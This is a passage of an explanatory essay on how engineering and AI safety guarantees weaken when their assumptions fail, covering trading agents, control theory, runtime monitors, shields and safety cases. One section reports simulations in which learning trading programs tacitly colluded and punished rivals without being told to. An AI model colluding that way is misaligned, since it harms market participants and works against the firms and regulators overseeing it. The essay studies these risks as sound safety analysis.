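Kohli also tested a narrower circuit breaker, which limits the agents' trading to 10% of a day's volume once it passes 20%. This reduced the worst falls by 35%, or by 63% when combined with varied settings and slower trading. In the combined test, the breaker was active on fewer than 1% of days because the other two measures had made it mostly unnecessary.

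These results depend on agents that follow fixed rules rather than language models. The simulation also has no professional traders who could anticipate the agents' sales. Such traders might buy at the lower price and dampen the fall, or sell first and deepen it.

### When AI traders steady the market

AI traders could also make markets calmer. Danielsson and the economist Andreas Uthemann argue that after a modest shock, AI systems may quickly recognise that prices have fallen too far and buy, which limits the fall. But if the shock threatens their survival, their best response may be to sell before everyone else does. Fast systems that reason alike could then all sell at once, and a crisis that used to take days could take minutes or hours.

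The error gain would then depend on the size of the shock. Suppose AI traders respond to each 1% fall by buying enough to raise prices by 0.3%. The gain is −0.3, and a 1% shock ends as a fall of about 0.8%. But if a 5% fall brings the traders to their loss limits, and each further 1% fall makes them sell enough to lower prices by another 1.1%, the gain becomes 1.1. Tests with only small shocks would correctly show that AI had made the market safer against small shocks, but they would not show the danger from larger ones.

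Kohli's results partly fit this, since the agents deepened the sudden crash of 2020 but not the slower one of 2008. Meng and Chen also accept that AI can improve prices and reduce costs when systems are varied and feedback is weak. But nobody has yet observed a severe crisis in a market where autonomous AI agents do much of the trading, so the evidence for both halves of the argument comes mostly from theory and simulation.

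A market can also look calm because traders are not competing. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators that learned to trade by trial and error. The programs learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which kept their profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. In some simulations, they learned to punish rivals who traded more. In others, they all learned to avoid aggressive trading because it had gone badly by chance early on. Prices contained less information as a result. Testing one program alone could not have revealed this effect. The programs were simple and the market was artificial, so the results do not show that real firms' systems collude.

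### The Bank of England's warnings in 2026

The Bank of England has taken these possibilities seriously but has not treated them as an immediate danger. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned about semi-autonomous "deep trading agents" in 2024. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

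In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected the committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It said it was running simulations to study whether AI agents would copy one another's trades and so deepen sell-offs (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, gave a fuller account in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift. Regulators would therefore have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

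Breeden described work with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on which features of an agent's design cause herding. The researchers could also examine whether an agent's objectives should include the public interest. Another option is a market-wide limit or kill switch for use "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Breeden thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes.

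A kill switch would need careful design. If Danielsson and Uthemann are right, some AI traders will buy while others sell, and a switch that stops them all would stop the buyers too. Kohli's breaker instead limits the amount of trading, though it applies to purchases as well as sales.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech the Bank of England lists as "Principals and Agents". According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning traders' willingness to buy and sell when others need them to. The concern about collusion resembles what Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in simulation.

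Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within defined restrictions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. These figures cover firms across financial services, so they do not measure how much trading is done by agents.

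The committee also noted that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. Business Quarter reports that this could happen even if every AI system worked as its developers intended. In that case, testing each system separately would not be enough, because the error gain depends on how many other systems react to the same prices, and how quickly.

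## How guarantees weaken when their assumptions fail, and what can be done

When a certificate's condition A is false, the damage depends on how the guarantee weakens. In some systems, the possible error grows in proportion to the violation. In others, it grows slowly up to a threshold, beyond which it has no limit. Some guarantees fail completely after any violation, however small.

### Input-to-state stability

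Suppose a drone hovers over a marked point. Wind pushes it sideways at up to 0.3 metres per second, and its controller pulls it back each second at half its current distance from the point. If x is the distance and u the push of the wind, x changes at the rate −0.5x + u. After t seconds, the distance is at most

e^(−0.5t) × starting distance + 2 × strongest push.

A drone that starts 10 metres from its target will be within 0.7 metres of it after 10 seconds. If the wind is twice as strong as assumed in the certificate, the limit rises to 1.3 metres. This weaker guarantee is still useful, and an engineer can calculate it in advance.

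Control engineers call this property input-to-state stability. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, defines it by the inequality

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |u| so far).

The error is never more than the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting error and fades to zero, and the other, given by γ, depends only on the largest disturbance. For linear systems, γ multiplies the largest disturbance by a constant, so the long-run error grows in proportion. For nonlinear systems, γ can be any continuous function that starts at zero and keeps increasing, so doubling the disturbance might quadruple the error. The definition requires only that such a function exists, but a useful certificate also has to give its values.

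A system can settle when nothing disturbs it and still lack this property. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives an example in which x changes at the rate −x + (x² + 1)u, where u is the disturbance. Without a disturbance, x returns to zero from any starting point. With a constant disturbance of 1, x goes to infinity in a finite time, about 2.4 seconds if it starts at zero. From some starting points, even a disturbance that fades away can drive x to infinity.

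The example comes from a common design method. The controller cancels the plant's instability exactly, but the plant multiplies any error in the command by x² + 1. Sontag notes that whenever a plant can be stabilised, some other controller will make it input-to-state stable. Here, adding −x to the command is enough, and the same disturbance then moves x only to about 0.57. This requires a stronger actuator, because the original command never exceeds 1 in size, while the new one grows without limit as x does.

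### Thresholds

In the error recurrence, the worst-case error is the fresh error multiplied by 1/(1 − a), as long as the gain a is below 1. This factor rises slowly at first, from 1 when a is 0 to 2 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.75, then sharply, to 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At a gain of 1 or more, the error has no limit.

A rise in the gain, the fraction of an error that carries over to the next step, is hard to notice while the gain is low. An increase of 0.01 enlarges the worst-case error by 2% at a gain of 0.5, by 11% at 0.9, and by 100% at 0.98. The time an error takes to shrink is a clearer warning sign. An error halves in one step at a gain of 0.5, in about 7 steps at 0.9, and in 69 steps at 0.99. Operators could measure this time by introducing small, harmless errors, though the gain may be different for large ones.

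Limited actuators create a similar threshold. In another of Sontag's examples, x changes at the rate −arctan(x) + u, so the pull back towards zero never exceeds about 1.57. A constant disturbance of 1 moves x to 1.6, a disturbance of 1.5 moves it to 14, and one of 1.56 moves it to 93, but a disturbance of 1.6 makes x grow without limit.

Two stable systems can also become unstable when they are connected. Suppose system A's output is at most 0.8 times its input, and system B's is at most 1.1 times its input. If each feeds the other, one pass round the loop multiplies a signal by at most 0.88, so disturbances die out, which is a simple case of the small-gain theorem. If an update raises B's figure to 1.3, the product is 1.04 and the theorem no longer applies, even though A and B are each still stable alone. Certifying each system separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the pair is stable,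 unless signals run only one way. Sontag shows that a chain of input-to-state stable systems is always input-to-state stable.

### Guarantees that end at the first violation

In reactive synthesis, software builds a controller from a formal specification. The standard method looks for any controller that makes "if A, then G" true, where A is the assumption about the environment and G is the guarantee. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) describes what can go wrong. Suppose a flight control system has to serve every plane on time, assuming that no more than 100 arrive at once. If 101 arrive, A is false, so "if A, then G" is true whatever the system does next. A controller that then serves none of them still meets its specification. The software may even select such a controller if its circuit is smaller.

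A controller can also make A false by its own actions. In another example, the system must grant every request, assuming that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before getting an answer. If the system never grants anything, the people making requests cannot satisfy both assumptions, so the system meets its specification by doing nothing. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

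Many guarantees outside synthesis end just as abruptly. One irreversible mistake is enough to void a guarantee that assumes mistakes can be repaired, and one open internet connection can make a test unsafe if its safety depends on a sealed sandbox. Losing a guarantee does not necessarily lead to an accident. A well-designed flight control system might cope with 101 planes, but nobody has shown that it will.

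### Wider proofs and graceful degradation

The most direct remedy is to prove the guarantee for more environments, but this usually reduces performance. A car travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop. If a wet road halves its deceleration, it needs 50 metres. For the proof to cover both kinds of road, the car must leave 50 metres on dry days too, unless it can reliably tell the two apart. Bloem and colleagues add that engineers usually include an assumption only because they need it, so they can rarely remove it.

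Engineers can test how far a system's assumptions can be violated before it becomes unsafe. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) search simulations for small deviations that make a learned controller break a safety requirement. For a drone, a deviation might be a heavier load or a stronger wind. Each failure they find puts an upper limit on the controller's tolerance. A search that finds no failures proves much less, because it might have missed a deviation that causes one.

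Another remedy is graceful degradation, which means designing a system to lose as little as possible when A fails. Bloem and colleagues compare several methods, including these four.

| Method | What the controller does when A fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error-resilient | Keeps G in full if at most k violations occur between calm periods | Promises nothing after more than k violations |
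| Robust | Limits how badly it breaks G for each violation of A | Prepares for the worst case, so it may do less than it could in a friendlier environment |
| Best-effort | Uses a strategy that no other strategy beats in some cases while matching it in the rest | Doesn't say how often it will succeed |
| Human fallback | Warns a person a minimum number of steps before a possible failure | Needs a person who is available and able to help |

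The robust method can make a guarantee weaken in proportion to the number of times its assumptions are violated, instead of ending at the first violation. Suppose a system has to grant two kinds of request but never both at once, and its guarantee assumes that the two never arrive together. If they do, a controller built by the standard method may ignore every later request, while a robust controller can ignore one of the two and then continue normally.

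Bloem and colleagues set four goals for a controller: it should meet its guarantee whenever its assumption about the environment holds, do as well as possible when the assumption fails, keep trying when success isn't certain, and help the environment satisfy the assumption. None of the methods they reviewed met all four. Graceful degradation also requires someone to decide which guarantees matter most, since a controller can't determine whether it is better to delay one plane for an hour or ten planes for six minutes.

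### Monitoring assumptions at run time

A system can check its assumptions while it runs. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this for a shield, which is software that blocks a learning agent's unsafe actions. GR(1) is a restricted logical language that makes synthesis fast. In one of the paper's two test cases, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, its two rules contradict each other and its behaviour is undefined.

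Georgescu and colleagues add a checker that watches for violations. When it finds one, it pauses the agent, and other software rewrites the specification. This software first weakens the assumptions to fit what has happened, and weakens the guarantees only if no shield can meet them under the new assumptions. In the mine pump and in Seaquest, an Atari game, agents with the adaptive shield earned close to the best possible reward while obeying the shield's rules.

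After a repair, however, the shield enforces a weaker specification. When water and methane are both present, one safety rule requires the pump to be on and another requires it to be off, so one of them has to be relaxed. It would be better for a mine engineer to choose which one in advance than for software to choose during the emergency. The method also assumes that pausing is safe, but the water may keep rising while the agent waits.

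An alarm helps only if it comes before recovery is impossible. Take the earlier example of a quantity x that changes at the rate x + u, where even full force can't stop the growth once x is above 1. If the controller does nothing until someone responds to an alarm, x grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. The alarm therefore has to sound at these levels:

| Time needed to respond | Highest useful alarm level |
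|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.90 |
| 1 second | 0.37 |
| 4 seconds | 0.018 |
| 10 seconds | 0.00005 |

In a fast amplifying environment, a monitor has to trigger an automatic response, because a person would be too slow. US guidance, for example, assumed that airline pilots take four seconds to respond. The alarm threshold also has to be larger than the sensor's normal variation. If readings vary by 0.02, an alarm set at 0.018 will keep sounding when nothing is wrong.

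Some monitors gain time by checking predictions. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026) describes monitors that combine a record of what has happened with forecasts of what may happen next. The paper notes that the checks have to be fast, because an autonomous system may generate thousands of possible behaviours up to 30 seconds ahead. The forecasts can come from a learned model that has no guarantee of its own. That makes the method practical, but it adds the assumption that the forecasts include the dangers that matter. The monitor can miss a danger that appears in none of them.

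Someone also has to write the rules that a monitor checks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for systems in which learned software controls physical equipment, suggests that large AI models could draft these rules from written requirements and verification results. The rules would define when operators should intervene instead of accepting the learned controller's behaviour. People would have to review the drafts, because a mistranslated rule would make the monitor check for the wrong thing.

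False alarms are another problem. A monitor that checks once a second and is wrong once in 10,000 checks produces nearly nine false alarms a day. If the assumption really fails once a year, operators will see more than 3,000 false alarms for each real one.

A monitor cannot detect the violation of an assumption that has no deadline. If a certificate assumes that help will eventually arrive, an hour without help does not violate the assumption, because help could still come. Engineers can instead assume that help arrives within ten minutes, which a monitor can check with a clock. This assumption is stronger and will fail more often, but the monitor can detect when it fails.

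### Lowering the gain

Reducing the error gain makes every violation less harmful. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.8, for example, cuts the worst-case error by three-quarters. Acting more slowly can reduce the gain when a system overreacts, as it did for the travel-time app that moved its forecast only part of the way. When each error causes a larger one in the same direction, slowing down only delays the growth. At a gain of 1.1, an error doubles in about seven rounds, which is seven minutes if a round takes a minute and a week if it takes a day. A week may be long enough for people to step in. But acting more slowly also delays the response to real changes, and the controller of an unstable aircraft can't wait at all.

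Reducing exposure works in more cases. Suppose 100 trading programs respond to falling prices by selling, and each program's sales lower the price by a further 2% of the original fall, for a combined gain of 2. If every program manages only 40% as much money, the gain drops to 0.8, so each further fall is smaller than the last. But this gives up most of the business, and it requires someone with authority over all the programs, because each owner sees a gain of only 0.02. A market circuit breaker limits exposure only during the emergency, so it gives up less business, but the sellers still have the same reasons to sell.

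Diversity can have the same effect without reducing the amount of money. If only 40 of the 100 programs react to any particular fall, the gain is again 0.8. But the programs have to differ in how they react, as the selling rules in Kohli's simulation do, so using different AI providers may not be enough.

The benefit of diversity is hard to quantify in a safety certificate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They have little doubt that adding a second, independently developed system improves reliability, but engineers can rarely show by how much because they can't assume that the two systems fail independently. Diversity and spare capacity may help most against events the designers never planned for, but they can also make a system more expensive and less well suited to the events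 it was designed to handle.

Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that protective mechanisms can make accidents more likely to run out of control if they tie the parts of a system more closely together. For example, a backup may depend on the same network as the main system. They recommend simple, separate guards that watch a few outside measurements, much as a doctor monitors temperature and heart rate without modelling every organ.

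### How to record assumptions

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The failures came from requirements that left out a hazard or misdescribed the environment. On the 737 MAX, for instance, the requirements did not properly address a fault in a single sensor. If AI follows the same pattern, developers should spend more effort on finding missing assumptions than on proving the software correct under the assumptions they already have. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise Guaranteed Safe AI because its three components don't explicitly include a search for hazards.

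In their own method, Assurance 2.0, a safety case is a tree of claims in which every branch has to end in evidence, a stated assumption or a residual risk that someone has accepted. Reviewers attach "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. Before the case is complete, its authors have to refute each defeater or list it as a residual risk. They can keep refuted defeaters on record so that later reviewers see which doubts others have already considered.

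A robotaxi company might claim that a remote helper answers every car within 30 seconds. A reviewer could attach the defeater that a blackout may make hundreds of cars request help at the same time. The company would then need evidence from a simulated blackout, a rule that removes cars from the road before a queue forms, or a signed statement that it accepts the risk. The method still relies on someone thinking of the blackout, but it keeps the doubt from being forgotten after that.

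Current research papers seldom record assumptions this well. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical equipment. The papers often left assumptions about sensors and perception vague and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks. Many safety guarantees held only if the system started in a suitable state. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin ask researchers to state these starting conditions, describe and test the limits of sensors, specify what they assume about neural networks, and report uncertainty in a structured way.

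The survey left out research on security and on interaction with people, so assumptions about attackers and human helpers are probably more common than its counts suggest. It also excluded untestable statements, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". Safety cases should exclude them too, because no observation could show that such an assumption has failed.

### Whether the complaint applies to every guarantee

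A critic might reply that if hidden conditions discredit AI certificates, they should discredit all of engineering too, because every guarantee needs assumptions. A bridge engineer, for example, assumes that steel has a certain strength, and nobody considers bridge calculations worthless for that reason.

A guarantee does depend on its assumptions, which the survey by Li and colleagues defines as necessary conditions. But some assumptions can weaken a certificate much more than others. Suppose two certificates each depend on an assumption that has a 1% chance of being false. If the assumption is false, the worst-case error rises by a tenth under one certificate and becomes unbounded under the other. The certificates are not equally good, even though their assumptions are equally likely to fail.

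It also matters whether the system itself can make the assumption false. Prices change when a certified trading program sells, and borrowers change their behaviour when a lender starts to score them, whereas certifying a bridge doesn't weaken its steel. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a strong assumption: a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This is much more convincing than an estimate that such an explosion is unlikely, and operators can't change it from the control room.

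The objection therefore defeats only the crude version of the complaint, which treats any assumption as a flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a proof stronger in principle than statistical testing if doubts about its assumptions have been dealt with, because the proof covers every condition within its scope.

### Safety measures that raise the eventual damage

A stranger objection is that safety measures may do harm by working for a while before they fail. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would let her climb higher and make her fall worse, so it would be kinder to refuse.

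Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

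If all four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers who reject the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, from the argument because a sterile scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who deny that failure is certain because safety might improve faster than danger grows. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limit how reliable it can become. If the chance of failure never drops below 1% a year, the chance of a failure within 200 years is at least 86%. They add that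 safety needs precision while damage doesn't, and that even if AI's protective and harmful powers grow equally, harm will sometimes get ahead by chance.

Others accept that failure will come but want to reduce the damage, for example with a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures can also change when failures happen. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure, and a failure that is sure to happen in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If a measure makes failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average time stays the same, but the average damage rises to 125.

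A further reply is that the size of the first failure is the wrong measure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, when we can save only the village. They agree that we should save it, even though the first disaster will then be larger, but they doubt that AI disasters would be so independent of one another. They are also sceptical that people would learn from failures, or that AI's benefits could outweigh a catastrophe, but admit that they have no decisive argument against the most optimistic view of learning.

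This argument relies too heavily on failure being certain to work against AI safety in general. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI is certain to fail in year 5 and do 25 units of damage. With the measure, it either fails in year 10 and does 100 units of damage or never fails. The measure reduces expected damage if the chance of failure with it is below 25%. It can therefore help even though the limits on human reliability make it unlikely that this chance will reach zero.

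The argument is stronger against measures that only delay failure. If the error gain is above 1, for example, making fresh errors smaller only postpones a large one. If the operators put the system in charge of more during the delay, much as banks take larger positions when measured risk is low, the eventual failure will do more damage.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that some safety measures differ from the climber's chalk. Handles fixed to the cliff would help her avoid a fall and also let her slow one down, so they could be worth installing even if she climbs higher. Measures that bring the error gain below 1, or limit how much a system controls, work like the handles. Developers can make measures that work like chalk less dangerous by giving a system more power only when they have evidence that its errors die out. A long period without accidents is not enough evidence, because the errors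 may only be small so far.
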